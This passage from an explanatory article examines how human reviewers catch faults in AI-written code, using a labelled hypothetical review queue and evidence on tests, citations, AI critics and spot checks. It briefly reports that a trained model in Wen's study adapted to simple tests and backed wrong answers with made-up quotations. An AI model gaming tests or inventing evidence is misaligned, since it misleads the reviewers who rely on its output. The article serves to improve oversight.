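These reviewers' approvals without comment roughly doubled, and the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, so they did not become cynical. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those marked as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. Reviewers may have been warier of the marked changes, or those changes may have been more complex.

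The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a reversal. Nobody knew in advance which changes were faulty, so the data can't show how many faults reviewers missed or how much sound code they delayed.

### A queue with few faults

When time is short, false alarms use up hours that reviewers need for real faults. A hypothetical team receives 1,000 AI-written code changes, 20 of them faulty. Reviewers skim every change and fully check the suspicious ones, which takes 30 minutes each and always gives the right answer. At first their skimming has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0.5. A manager then circulates a blanket warning that AI code is unreliable, which lowers c to 0 and leaves d′ unchanged.

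In the last row of the table, the team replaces the warning with an automatic test, run before review, that half the faulty changes and 1% of the sound ones fail. Reviewers fully check every change that fails, then skim the rest as they did before. All the numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that faults the test misses are no harder to spot than those it catches.

| Approach | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound changes fully checked (of 980) | Hours of full checks |
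|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming, no warning | 12 | 104 | 58 |
| Skimming after a blanket warning | 15 or 16 | 222 | 119 |
| Automatic test, then skimming | 16 | 112 | 64 |

The warning leads the team to catch three or four more faults but also to spend 61 extra hours, or about 17 hours for each additional fault. The extra time would be worthwhile if a typical missed fault could expose patients' records, but not if it would only misalign a button. The test catches slightly more faults than the warning does, with about half the checking.

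Now suppose the team has only 60 hours. Before the warning, it could check every change it found suspicious and catch 12 faults. After the warning, it finds about 238 changes suspicious but has time to check only 120. If reviewers check them in the order they arrive, they will catch about 8 faults instead of 12. They could avoid this loss by checking the most suspicious changes first, but those are nearly the same changes they would have checked without the warning. For a team with no spare time, a blanket warning that doesn't improve reviewers' skill can at best leave the result unchanged.

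Reviewers who face too many suspicious changes may also rush the full checks or approve the rest without reading them. This pressure may partly explain the approvals without comment at He's company, although reviewers can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully.

### Supports that give reviewers something to check

Tests have some of the strongest evidence behind them, provided that faulty work fails them. In Wen's programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, about 34 per problem on average, written without a time limit. Those tests exposed wrong programs that had passed everything a hurried reviewer tried. But the trained model had adapted to simple tests, and a test becomes less useful as a model adapts to it. In the invented queue, if only 10% of faulty changes failed the automatic test instead of half, the team would catch about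 13 faults rather than 16. Teams therefore have reason to keep some tests out of the system's training and to include unusual inputs.

Cited sources can also help. According to Palod's summary, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained inconsistencies. But a citation is only useful if someone opens it, since a model can invent evidence, as Wen's did when it supported wrong answers with made-up quotations. For research, the equivalent of opening the source is looking at the full list of experiments, including the failed ones.

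Direct evidence supports using AI critics on ordinary code, especially when a person filters their comments. Critics can also help reviewers decide which answers to check first. McAleese's team rated the quality of critiques automatically and found that when people started with the answers whose critiques scored highest, they were more likely to find a real problem and found fewer false ones. This could give a tired reviewer a better order for working through a queue, which a blanket warning can't do.

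A team can use spot checks to estimate how common faults are and decide where to set its threshold. If it thoroughly checks 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds two faults, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 7%. If it finds none, the rate is probably below about 3%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number checked. The sample has to include work that no person would otherwise have reviewed. The checkers also need more time or better evidence than the original reviewers had, because developers who spot-check persuasive output can be misled as well, as Wen and colleagues point out.

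Feedback from such checks could correct a reviewer's beliefs about how often faults occur, but it is less likely to teach her to recognise them. Practice with feedback alone did little for people judging AI images, whereas the intelligence analysts improved after a lesson on specific flaws. A reviewer who missed an error in a program should therefore learn what the error was and which test would have exposed it.
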